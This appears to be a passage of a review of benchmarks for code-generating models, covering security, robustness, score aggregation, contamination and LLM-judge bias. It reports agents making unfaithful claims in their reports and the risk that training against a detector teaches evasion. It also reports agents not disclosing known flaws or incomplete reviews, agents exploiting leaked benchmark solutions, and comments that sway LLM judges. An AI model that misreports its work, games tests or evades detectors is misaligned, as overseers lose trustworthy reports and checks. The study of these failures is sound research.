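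More specific instructions can also help a model detect false claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to look for the types of false claim they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample of reports, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The researchers caution that their annotations may share errors with the detector, and that training an agent against an imperfect detector could teach it to evade detection instead of reporting accurately.

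## Whether code stays secure when the request or the surrounding code changes

Most security benchmarks use one wording of each request and one version of the code around it. A user who words the request differently, or whose project already contains careless code, may get a less secure program. To measure this, researchers keep the task the same, change the prompt or the surrounding code, and check the generated programs for security flaws.

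*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) used CWEVAL's functional and security tests and found that changing a single character in a prompt can affect both whether the resulting code works and whether it is secure. Establishing which changes do the most damage is harder.

### Removing phrases from the request

*The Language of Security* (Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 programming requests that involve a security risk but never mention security. A parser split each request into phrases and clauses, and each variant left out one phrase or clause. This gave 4,320 variants each for Python, Java and C. Three open models, Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4 and Athene-V2 72B, wrote about 40,000 programs in total. CodeQL then scanned the programs, and a program counted as vulnerable if it had at least one warning with a CWE type.

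Removing a phrase made little difference on average. Each cell gives the share of programs that CodeQL flagged, first for the original requests and then for the variants.

| Model | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40.7% → 45.5% | 10.1% → 10.1% | 1.4% → 0.3% |
| Phi-4 | 38.0% → 45.2% | 9.2% → 8.4% | 0.7% → 0.5% |
| Athene-V2 72B | 37.3% → 39.1% | 5.5% → 9.6% | 1.4% → 0.5% |

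(The paper's text says that the Python rates fell, but its own figures show a rise.)

Cicalese and colleagues report much larger effects for particular removals. They measure these with a risk ratio, which is the share of variants flagged in one group divided by the share flagged in all the others. In Python, the ratio was 1.7 to 1.9 for removing words such as "how" or "when", and up to 2.2 for cutting something from a late sentence. In Java, it was 1.6 to 2.3 for cuts to the first sentence. They suggest that the first sentence defines the task, while later ones often set the limits that keep a program safe.

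The choice of comparison group weakens these results. Only a request with at least six sentences can lose part of its sixth sentence, so that group contains only long requests. If long requests tend to describe riskier programs, the group would have a high rate of flagged programs whatever the parser removed. A fairer test would compare each variant with its original request. In Java, for example, Phi-4's risk ratio for cuts to the first sentence was 2.3, the highest in the study, but CodeQL flagged 8.55% of those programs, less than the 9.17% for the original requests. Some groups are also very small. The percentages for "how" and "when" are consistent with a group of only 27 variants per language.

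Removing a phrase such as "after checking the password" can also change what program the user is asking for. The study therefore measures the effect of missing information as well as sensitivity to wording. *RealSWE* found that missing information did far more harm than casual phrasing. Cicalese and colleagues conclude that code may not stay secure when a request is paraphrased, but they did not test any paraphrases.

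*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found a larger effect when it made prompts less well formed. The share of programs that handled errors and unusual conditions poorly rose from 23% at the best of four prompt levels to 59% at the worst, and the share with faulty access control rose from 14% to 50%. All ten models produced less secure code overall. Some flaws, such as those in cryptography, depended less on the prompt, perhaps because a model can avoid them by recalling a standard library or pattern.

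### Secure and insecure code nearby

A coding agent usually reads parts of a project before adding to it, so it can repeat existing flaws in the new code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in how secure the existing code was.

In their first experiment, an agent wrote a web back end in a folder next to up to five finished applications, its "neighbours". There were 96 tasks (24 applications in four frameworks), and each agent attempted every task three times. The new application did not need its neighbours, but each neighbour could have at least one of the same types of flaw as the new application. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of every neighbour, and also ran the tasks with no neighbours. A program succeeded only if it passed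 all the functional and security tests.

The second experiment used 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred. The researchers deleted the code there and had agents write it again, five times in each of two versions of the project. The versions differed in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check. An attempt succeeded if the project built and an input known to trigger the original error did not crash it.

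Both experiments tested GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the second also tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The prompts in these runs did not mention security or the existing code.

| Comparison | Average change in success rate | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Back ends: insecure neighbours instead of none | −3.4 points | −2.1 to −4.5 |
| Back ends: secure neighbours instead of none | +4.4 points | +1.4 to +9.0 |
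| C and C++: insecure similar code instead of secure | −35.4 points | −25.0 to −49.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop in the C and C++ projects, from 91% to 42%, which is far too large to be due to chance. The back-end effects are less certain, because each rate comes from 288 attempts and chance could explain a drop of two to five points for any one agent. But all three agents' rates fell, and they fell further when the prompt told the agents to follow the existing code's style.

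Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in C and C++ because the agents had to rely on the surrounding code to complete the task. The experiment had no neutral version of these projects, so it cannot separate the harm done by insecure code from the help given by secure code. Its test of whether the code works is also weak, since code can build without working correctly.

The agents seem to have copied specific patterns rather than become careless in general. The effects were small and inconsistent when the neighbouring back ends had only flaws that could not occur in the new application. When the researchers asked three of the agents why they had written flawed C or C++ code as they did, the agents cited similar flawed code in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation may not give the real reason for its output, but the experiment supports this one, because changing the similar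 code also changed what the agents wrote.

When asked in a separate conversation whether their code had any bugs, the same agents identified the specific flaw 69.9% of the time. They rarely mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8% of its flawed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent may find a flaw during a review that it had not noticed while writing, so the agents did not necessarily hide what they knew.

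An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. In *SoK*, a review of 149 papers with new experiments, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models flawed and repaired versions of 200 short functions as examples for new code. Seeing the flawed version raised the rate of flawed code by only 1.0 to 5.5 points, which was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that models resist copying flaws from a single example.

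This experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. With 200 programs in each group and about 45% of them flawed to begin with, a difference of less than about ten points would usually not be statistically significant. The gap between secure and insecure neighbours in the back-end experiment was only 7.8 points. The 35-point gap in C and C++ is harder to reconcile with the earlier result, but those agents had a whole project to draw on and needed it to finish the task. The models also differed, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference matters most.

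### Whether the prompt should mention security

Benchmarks differ in whether they ask for secure code. BaxBench's baseline prompt and the Last Secure Code Benchmark's specifications don't mention security, but in the main SusVibes runs, Zhao and colleagues told agents to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". Scores from the two kinds of prompt are not comparable, because prompts that don't mention security measure a model's default behaviour, while prompts that ask for it measure how well the model complies.

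One reason to leave security out of a benchmark's prompts is that many users never think to mention it. A competent programmer would also check an uploaded file's name without being told, and a reminder reveals part of what the benchmark is testing. However, a prompt that doesn't mention security leaves real requirements unstated, such as which data is private. A company can also put a standing security instruction in its agents' settings, so a score measured without one may understate how secure the company's code will be. And if a model fails despite a reminder, the failure is less likely to be a simple oversight.

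The choice matters because security reminders often help current agents. In Sun and colleagues' study, a single sentence recommending good security practice substantially raised the joint rate of all three agents when they wrote back ends with no neighbours. In the C and C++ projects, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 91% to 100% beside secure code and from 42% to 68% beside insecure code, which still left a gap of 32 points. Telling agents to avoid bringing in bugs from existing code also reduced the harm from insecure code, but in the back-end tasks it made them benefit less from secure neighbours too. This instruction seems to have made them rely less on existing code in general rather than choose the good parts.

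A general reminder works better for some flaws than for others. With a one-sentence reminder, the three models that gained most on the Last Secure Code Benchmark reached a joint rate of about 50% for path handling and memory safety. But Wu and colleagues found that the models' rates for exposure of private information and server-side request forgery stayed near the bottom.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *RealSec-bench*. According to the abstract, general security guidelines often stopped code from compiling and did not reliably prevent flaws. The benchmark has 105 Java functions from real projects, each with a flaw that CodeQL found and people confirmed. Models rewrote the functions with and without five guidelines, such as validating input and using trusted cryptography. CodeQL checked the results, and a panel of language models reviewed its warnings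 to remove false alarms. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of functions.

| Model | Working, without → with guidelines | Working and secure, without → with guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 → 10 | 5 → 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 → 17 | 6 → 9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14 → 13 | 6 → 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 → 12 | 6 → 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 → 13 | 4 → 7 |
| All five, out of 525 | 68 → 65 | 27 → 30 |

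Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost more than one working function, and DeepSeek-V3 gained four. These numbers support the claim that guidelines are unreliable, but not the claim that they often break code. The differences in the joint rate are too small to show benefit or harm.

The design also gave the guidelines little chance to help. The models had to return a single function with no helper functions, and unlike coding agents, they could not build the project to find their mistakes. Log injection, the flaw with the lowest pass rates in Veracode's tests, accounted for 56.2% of the tasks. A general rule about injection covered this flaw but did not mention logs. The only guideline that mentioned them was about keeping sensitive data out of logs, which is a different problem.

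Other studies found small or mixed effects. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave five models 50 prompts each, and explicit security instructions lowered the average share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8%. *CodeAssay* (2026) found no significant change in correctness for any of seven models and no consistent drop in analyser warnings, though it cautions that its two analysers cannot show whether security improved.

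In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), two coding tools built 400 web applications. Adding a paragraph of security requirements to the prompt reduced the number of reported flaws by about a third, but it also roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications relied on. The rate of known serious flaws per package stayed the same, so the applications inherited more of them in total. A benchmark that scanned only the new code would miss this increase.

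*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gave a model detailed security requirements for BaxBench tasks. Of the programs that worked, 86% withstood every attack, compared with 65% without a security reminder. But the number of programs that were both functional and secure barely differed, at 18 of 28 with the requirements and 17 of 28 without a reminder. The requirements may have made working code safer but left fewer programs that worked, which can't be seen from the security rate among working programs alone. With only 28 attempts in each group, the test could also have missed a modest increase in the share of programs that were both functional and secure.

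Reminders help most clearly in studies of recent agents that can build and run their code, and in benchmarks that attack the finished program. The weakest results come mostly from studies that use older models or static analysers. Because these studies differ in their models, tools, tasks and oracles, it is not yet clear which difference explains the contrast.

### Security gains beyond cooperative prompts

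In all of these prompts, the user either wants secure code or at least does not try to get insecure code. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), a paper for an AAAI symposium, questions whether reported security gains would hold under less favourable conditions. It reviews five methods for making generated code safer, including SVEN and SafeCoder. Developers of such methods often report that more than 80% of the resulting code is secure, but they mostly test clear prompts that resemble the training examples. Real requests may be vague or informal, and some may come from people trying to defeat the protection.

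The paper argues that security is a worst-case property because an attacker needs only one weakness, so an average over friendly prompts is a poor measure of the risk from a hostile one. It recommends varying the prompts and scoring security and function together. Even with the prompts unchanged, joint scoring would greatly change some results. SVEN, for example, has a security rate of 71.91% but a joint rate of only 29.14%.

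The paper's own test of rewording found a much smaller effect. When Tessa and colleagues rewrote a prompt in the style of a student's question, SafeCoder's security rate for one type of flaw fell from 89.0% to 86.3%, which they describe as minor sensitivity. They checked the code only with CodeQL. The new prompt also named a Python module that the original did not, so even this small drop may not come from the style alone. The argument for worst-case testing is sound, but this example gives little reason to think that SafeCoder's gains would disappear.

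Wu, Li and colleagues found stronger evidence of fragility, but in models that look for flaws rather than write code. They changed programs in ways that should not have affected the verdict, such as adding misleading names and superficial signs of protection. On average, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 4.4% in relative terms and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 19.1%. A model's accuracy on unaltered code poorly predicted how well it handled these changes. This fragility matters for security scores that depend on an LLM judge, because code that merely looks safe could score better.

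The same researchers found that a model's code can also become less secure after further training unrelated to code. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on online comments and had them solve HumanEval problems. The rate of flaws reported by two analysers rose by 16% in relative terms after training on ordinary comments and by 34% after training on toxic ones, while functional scores did not fall. However, HumanEval's tasks involve few security risks, and one of the analysers, Pylint, mainly checks code quality. The extra warnings are therefore weak evidence that the models had become more likely to write exploitable code.

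## Choosing the dimensions and combining the scores

To say which of two code models is more trustworthy, a researcher has to decide which dimensions count and how much a higher score on one dimension offsets a lower score on another. Researchers have made these choices very differently, so two trustworthiness test suites can have almost nothing in common.

### Four lists of dimensions

The survey by Yang and colleagues covers robustness, security, privacy, explainability, efficiency and usability, which are mostly properties of the model and of the experience of using it. The main security findings concern attacks on the model, such as planting malicious examples in its training data. Kadam points out that efficiency here means the resources needed to train and run the model, not the speed of the code it writes.

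*From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (Lu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) uses "code trustworthiness" differently, to mean how a model responds to requests for harmful programs. Its categories are toxicity, extreme risks, stereotypes, injustice, environmental harm and violations of social norms. When asked for a program that gives lower credit scores to people from groups that historically had less access to credit, Gemini Pro and GPT-4 wrote it and Llama-2 refused. The scheme ranks harmless, useful code highest and harmful code lowest, with refusals and harmless code of little use in between. A model could rank first and still write the upload function with its path traversal flaw, because a request to save a file isn't harmful.

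Although TREAT's full name includes "trustworthiness", it mainly measures how well models perform different tasks. Gao and colleagues tested 26 models on seven tasks: writing, summarising, translating, reviewing and reasoning about code, writing tests, and detecting vulnerable functions. They added three tasks that involve images of user interfaces, and the robustness test with rewritten programs. They acknowledge that TREAT does not test the security of generated code, so a model can earn credit for detecting vulnerable functions without being penalised for writing them.

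Kadam starts from ISO/IEC 25010, an international software quality standard whose 2023 edition has nine characteristics. The review uses four of them: functional suitability (measured as correctness), maintainability, performance efficiency and security. It leaves out others, such as compatibility and reliability, because researchers can rarely measure them on a single function or repository. Because the standard describes software products rather than the tools that write them, these four characteristics do not cover how a model responds to a reworded request or whether an agent's report is true.

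| Source | What it judges | What security means |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The model and its use | Mostly attacks on the model |
| Lu and colleagues | Responses to harmful requests | Not writing dangerous programs |
| Gao and colleagues | Skill at coding tasks, robustness | Spotting flaws in existing code |
| Kadam | The finished code | Flaws in the code the model wrote |

TrustLLM's six dimensions for general-purpose models would make a fifth list. None of these lists is wrong, but a claim that one model is more trustworthy than another means little unless the reader knows which list it is based on.

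Ease of measurement also influences the choice of dimensions. Of the studies in Kadam's review, 335 tried to improve efficiency, 182 security and 130 readability or maintainability. Yet an earlier review that Kadam summarises found that practitioners care most about maintainability and readability.

### Where dimensions overlap

Yang and colleagues note that the properties they examine overlap, and that robustness can be considered part of security. In one of their scenarios, a company uses a model to check every change to its software for vulnerable code. A malicious contributor makes small alterations to a harmful change until the model accepts it. This is both a robustness failure and a security problem. But when a user's typing errors lead a model to write a broken function, only robustness has failed.

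Overlap between dimensions matters when their scores are added together. A suite that scores robustness and security separately could penalise the same failure twice, giving it more weight than the designers intended. They could merge the two dimensions, but then a reader couldn't tell whether a low score came from poor handling of typing errors or from a weakness that an attacker could use.

A suite can also collect the data needed to score a dimension and then lose that information by averaging. TREAT uses three prompts for each task and reports the mean, which makes the task scores fairer because no model benefits from a lucky choice of wording. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's rank ranged from 3rd to 18th depending on the prompt, and a benchmark like ReCode would have counted such instability against the model.

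### Ways to combine the scores

The most cautious option is a profile, which lists the scores side by side. Kadam reports the four qualities this way and never merges them into one number. A profile is enough to rank two models when one is at least as good as the other on every dimension and better on at least one. Otherwise, the reader has to decide how to weigh the dimensions against each other.

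A weighted sum multiplies each score by its importance and adds the results. An average rank uses only each model's position on each dimension and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A requirement to pass every dimension sets a minimum score for each and rejects any model that falls below one.

The choice of rule can decide the winner. Take two invented models with these scores out of 100:

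| | Robustness | Transparency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 85 | 40 |
| Model B | 75 | 70 | 65 |

The two models change places repeatedly as the rule changes:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 71.7 | 70.0 | A |
| Weighted sum, security counts for half | 63.8 | 68.8 | B |
| Average rank, A and B only | 1.33 | 1.67 | A |
| Average rank, two more models added | 2.00 | 1.67 | B |
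| At least 60 on every dimension | Fails | Passes | B |

In the weighted sum, let w be the weight of security, with the rest split equally between robustness and transparency. Model A's total is 87.5(1 − w) + 40w and Model B's is 72.5(1 − w) + 65w. The totals are equal when 15(1 − w) = 25w, which gives w = 0.375. Model B is therefore the better choice for anyone who gives security more than 37.5% of the weight.

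The average ranks change because of the two added models, which score 60, 60, 50 and 55, 55, 55. Both are worse than Model B on every dimension, but both beat Model A on security, which pushes A from second place to fourth on that dimension. B now has the best average rank, even though neither A's nor B's scores have changed. Average ranks therefore depend on which other models the researchers test.

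The requirement to pass every check can also apply to each task instead of to the totals, as in the joint rate for function and security. As with that rate, the separate scores only set upper and lower limits on the result. If each invented score were the number of tasks passed out of the same 100, Model A would pass all three checks on between 15 and 40 tasks and Model B on between 10 and 65, so either model could be ahead. The lower limit is the sum of the three scores minus 200, and the upper limit is the lowest score.

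### What an average rank did in TREAT

TREAT's overall ranking covers only its seven general tasks. The robustness and image results are reported separately and do not affect it. GPT-5 ranks first overall, having come first in four tasks, second in two and last in code review. Its average position, calculated from the published scores, is about 4.9. The "Avg. Rank" column gives only the final order from 1 to 26, not these averages, so a reader can't see whether a model won narrowly or easily.

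GPT-5's last place means little. GPT-4o graded each review from 1 to 5 for its similarity to a human reviewer's comment on the same change, and the researchers multiplied the grade by 20. All 26 models scored between 26.9 and 31.7, so GPT-5 was about a quarter of a point behind the leader on the 1-to-5 scale. A model that pointed out a real problem the human hadn't mentioned would also get a low grade.

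More worryingly, OpenAI's o3-mini came fourth overall even though its accuracy in detecting vulnerable functions was 50.5%. About half of the functions in that test were vulnerable, so guessing would have done as well. Someone who chose o3-mini to review code for security flaws because of its overall rank would have made a poor choice.

Averaging the seven scores instead of the ranks would reorder the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is fifth in TREAT's ranking and o4-mini is seventh, but by average score o4-mini would be third (72.0) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet twelfth (66.9). Claude was 15 places and 40 points behind the leader in code reasoning, while o4-mini was 23 places but only 2.7 points behind the leader in code review.

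Averaging the scores also distorts the result. Scores for code reasoning span 69 points and those for code review span fewer than five, so reasoning affects the average far more even though the tasks have equal weights. Researchers could rescale every task to the same range, but that would magnify the tiny differences in code review, much as ranking does.

Lu and colleagues also rely on ranks, which they convert to a score:

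Score = (n − average rank) / (n − 1) × 100

where n is the number of models. Llama-2 scored 61.11, GPT-4 58.33, Mixtral 50 and Gemini Pro 38.88. These numbers look like percentages of safe code, but 50 only means that a model's average rank was in the middle. If every model wrote harmful programs, the one that was always least harmful would still score 100.

### The case for and against a single score

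A company choosing one model from several that each lead on some dimension will have to combine the scores somehow, perhaps by giving the most weight to the first one it saw. A published formula at least lets others see and dispute the weights. A single score also limits selective advertising, because when many scores are reported separately, nearly every developer can find one on which its model leads.

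The objection to a single score is that it can hide a failure that no other strength makes up for. A model's tolerance of typing errors doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a path traversal flaw in its code. Yet weighted sums and average ranks both let a high robustness score offset a low security score. In A.S.E, for instance, nearly all of o3's overall score came from stability.

The right weights also differ between users, so no fixed formula can suit all of them. A bank that puts generated code straight into a public service has more to lose from a security flaw than a student writing a program that only they will run. The student may care more about an accurate explanation.

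Requiring a model to pass everything prevents a strength in one area from hiding a weakness in another, but it can leave too little difference between models' scores. Kadam reports that almost all models score near zero when they have to meet five requirements at once on RACE, a benchmark whose prompts state requirements for readability and other qualities. Setting a minimum score for each dimension can also separate models that differ only by chance. If the minimum is 60, a model with 59 fails and one with 60 passes.

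FrontierCode grades both whether an agent's code works and how well it is written, and it publishes a combined score alongside the share of correct solutions. This is a sensible compromise, because readers can rank models by the combined score and still check whether a model ranks high because its code works. For security, a minimum score is easier to defend than a weight in the combined score, because high scores on other dimensions do not reduce the damage from an attack.

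### Whether the dimensions rise together

The choice of rule for combining scores would hardly matter if the best models were best at everything. Research on improving generated code provides little evidence on this, because most studies don't test it. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, 526 (84%) measured correctness, but only the 70 mentioned earlier (11%) measured any further quality. The share was low for every kind of technique, from 6% for methods in which a model criticises its own code to 13% for special prompts and for teams of agents. There is almost no evidence on whether making code more secure also makes it slower or harder to read.

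Correctness is the only side effect that researchers often check. The review contains 561 results in which a technique improved its target. Correctness also improved in 257 of them and was unchanged, mixed or worse in 143. The papers did not report correctness for the other 161. These counts are rough, because a language model extracted the results from the papers, and an independent coder who checked a sample disagreed with about a fifth of the directions of effect.

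Kadam also compared the qualities of thirteen current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, giving each model one attempt and no special technique. The table shows how each quality correlates with success on two kinds of task, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. The middle column covers programming contests held after 1 July 2026, and the last column covers DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks in real repositories.

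| Quality | Correlation with contest score | Correlation with DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | −0.96 (issues per thousand lines) | 0.91 (FrontierCode) |
| Security | 0.95 (CWEVAL), 0.97 (BaxBench) | 0.97 (SusVibes) |
| Efficiency | 0.22 (EvalPerf), 0.15 (Mercury) | 0.95 (GSO), 0.98 (SWE-fficiency) |

Better models therefore wrote cleaner and safer code, but on short problems their code was hardly any faster. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 69.8% of the contest problems and the open model gpt-oss-120b solved 21.9%, but their efficiency scores on EvalPerf were 78.1 and 79.4.

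Kadam concludes that efficiency does not rise with capability, but results on repository benchmarks show the opposite, probably because the two kinds of benchmark test different things. EvalPerf and Mercury measure the speed of code that a model writes to solve an ordinary problem. GSO and SWE-fficiency measure how well an agent makes existing software faster, and stronger agents are better at this, as they are at most tasks. Kadam's conclusion holds for the speed of code that models write by default.

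Part of the link between correctness and security comes from how the scores are calculated. CWEVAL, BaxBench and SusVibes report joint rates, which would rise with correctness even if half of every model's working programs were secure. Kadam's count of security warnings per thousand lines doesn't have this problem, and its correlation with the contest score was −0.97, so the link is probably real. But that count comes from an analyser, so it includes the analyser's errors. The three weakest models also solved fewer than 28% of the contest problems, while the other ten solved 41% to 70%. This gap can produce a high correlation even if the order among the top models is uncertain.

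However, a preprint from Sonar, a company that sells code analysis, found "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing solutions. Kadam also counted issues in failing code, so weaker models may have looked worse because their failed programs had more issues. Across the 26 models in TREAT, the correlation between writing correct code and detecting vulnerable functions, calculated from the published table, is only about 0.2. But those models are older, and recognising flaws in code is a different skill from writing code without them.

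Even when scores for two qualities rise together, one can remain much lower than the other. For each frontier model in Kadam's comparison, the share of SusVibes tasks on which it passed the functional tests was 38 to 44 percentage points higher than the share on which it passed the security tests.

A correlation across models also doesn't predict what happens when a developer changes one model or the way it is used. AutoSafeCoder, a system of cooperating agents, reduced security warnings in its code but lowered its HumanEval score from 90.9% to 87.8%. Another method returned analyser warnings to the model and kept a revision only if the tests still passed, and its share of correct programs rose by almost ten points. Whether making code safer reduces its correctness seems to depend partly on whether the technique checks correctness.

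Kadam's comparison includes neither robustness to rewording nor transparency, so it is unknown whether they follow the same pattern. One reason to doubt that they do is that GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the lead on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, but in OverclaimBench it almost never disclosed that a review was incomplete.

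## What makes the scores unreliable

Choosing the dimensions and weights carefully does not help if the scores are wrong. Benchmarks for robustness, transparency and security all need a set of tasks, a prompt and an oracle, so errors in any of these can affect every dimension.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company released a selection of 500 in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many faults remained. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 82 (59.4%).

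In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a helper function by name. A correct solution fails if it gives the function another name or doesn't need one. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered extra features. For example, one task's description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the original programmer fixed three bugs at once and the tests check all three. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

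OpenAI audited only tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. At least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too weak, because a wrong program that passes them doesn't show up as a failure.

OpenAI considered these 82 tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for the best model or programmer. Yet by September 2026 the leading system scored 97%, which means it failed only about 15 of the 500 tasks and passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed the missing details from each project's conventions, or the engineers may have been too pessimistic about some tasks. It may also have memorized the answers, which the score alone can't rule out.

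There is direct evidence that models remember some answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with this name in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This shows that they had seen some of the material, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores.

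The main remedy for contamination is to use new tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases when it questioned models. But Kadam cites a later audit in which agents exploited leaked solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks and scored much worse once the auditors removed the leaks. DeepSWE's developers avoided reusing existing fixes by writing 113 tasks and their tests from scratch. An independent judge disputed the test results in 1.4% of DeepSWE runs, compared with 32.4% of SWE-bench Pro runs. DeepSWE has been public since July 2026, however, so later models could train on it.

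Testing on old tasks can even reverse a conclusion. Kadam tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model, with 66 published techniques for improving generated code. Of these, 58 lowered the model's score on the EvalPlus versions of HumanEval and MBPP, but 44 raised it on contest problems published after its training data ended. Contamination may explain the difference, if the techniques disrupted answers that the model had memorised. But the model already solves 96% of HumanEval with the EvalPlus tests in one attempt, so it also had much more room to get worse there than to improve. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

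### Why rewriting known tasks is not enough

Altering old tasks takes less work than writing new ones, and many robustness tests already do it. The new wording no longer matches the training data, which can stop a model from completing a memorised passage. But a perturbation is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, so if the model still recognises the task, a memorised solution will pass, especially if the perturbation fully preserves the task's meaning.

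Some of the knowledge that helps a model comes from outside the benchmark. GPT-5.2, for example, seems to have learned about `edit_only` from Django's release notes. Rewording the bug report or renaming variables elsewhere in the project would leave that knowledge intact. A tester could make it useless only by changing what the tests require, which would create a new task.

Contamination also makes robustness scores harder to interpret. A model that remembers a solution under any wording looks robust, even if it is fragile on unfamiliar tasks. If it remembers the solution only when the text matches exactly, its score falls on reworded tasks because it can no longer rely on memory, and this can be mistaken for fragility. GPT-5.2's fall from 99% to about 76% on altered versions of CRUXEval could be an example of this second effect. Testers can investigate by making the same changes to tasks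 written after the model's training. If scores on old and new tasks of similar difficulty fall equally, contamination is an unlikely cause.

### The tester's own wording

Every benchmark wraps all its tasks in one prompt template, a set of instructions such as "decide whether this function is vulnerable and answer yes or no". A misleading word in one task affects only that result, but a template that happens to suit a particular model can raise its score on every task, and adding tasks will not correct this.

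Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked between 3rd and 18th in TREAT depending on which of three prompts it was given. Gao and colleagues made the prompts by taking one template for each kind of task from earlier benchmarks, having GPT-4o paraphrase it twice, and checking the paraphrases by hand. The choice of prompt affected models differently. When the models looked for vulnerable functions, GPT-4.1 did much better with the first template than with the other two, while Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked ten places lower with the first than with the second.

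Small changes in score can cause large changes in rank when models score close together. In vulnerability detection, 21 of the 26 models averaged between 50% and 62.5%, so a shift of a few points could move a model past many others. The ranking for test writing and code review was also sensitive to the template. In code reasoning and translation, where scores were much further apart, most models kept the same rank and none moved more than five places.

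TREAT averages scores over three templates, which only partly solves this problem. If wording typically shifts a model's score by three points, and the shifts are independent, averaging three templates reduces the error to 3/√3, or about 1.7 points. The benefit is probably smaller, because two of the templates are paraphrases of the third and may shift scores in similar ways. Templates written by different teams would give a better test. Publishing the range as well as the average would show readers which rankings depend on the wording.

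Averaging scores across prompt templates doesn't help if every template leaves out information the model needs. In the CRUXEval experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted most crashes correctly only when the prompt mentioned errors. Paraphrases of the standard prompt, which didn't mention errors, would probably all have given low scores.

### What sways an LLM judge

Transparency benchmarks rely heavily on LLM judges, because ordinary tests cannot measure whether an explanation is clear or a report is misleading. To find out what influences these judges, researchers need cases with known answers. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used programs that people had submitted to a beginners' programming contest. For each of five languages, they took 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect program, and removed all comments. They then edited the programs without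 changing their behavior, and asked language models whether each was correct.

These are GPT-4o's results for Python, converted from the published accuracies:

| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | All programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 60.8% |
| A comment reads "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 70.6% |
| Random letters replace variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 66.0% |
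| Comments describe a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 39.0% |

Half of the programs are correct, so the last column should always be 50%. A benchmark that used this judge could report scores from 39% to 71% for programs that behave identically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stricter but just as easy to influence. The "correct code" comment raised its overall acceptance rate from 42% to 59%.

In the paper, misleading comments lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge by 26.7 points on correct Java programs. But they also led it to reject more of the incorrect programs, so its accuracy over both groups fell only from about 75% to 69%. The comments mainly made the judge stricter and had less effect on its ability to tell good programs from bad ones. This is still a serious problem for a benchmark, because models differ in how they name variables and comment on their code, so a judge can be lenient with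 one model and strict with another.

Asking the judges to write test cases before deciding did not remove the bias. Testers could delete comments before the code is judged, but the variable names would remain, and judging readability requires the comments. All the judges in this experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

The instructions given to a judge can also affect its verdicts. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) examines how irrelevant cues in the prompt affect verdicts on code, and Kadam reports that the verdicts changed when the code stayed the same. The paper treats bias as a systematic shift, unlike random inconsistency. Adding tasks to a benchmark tends to cancel out random errors but does not remove a systematic shift.

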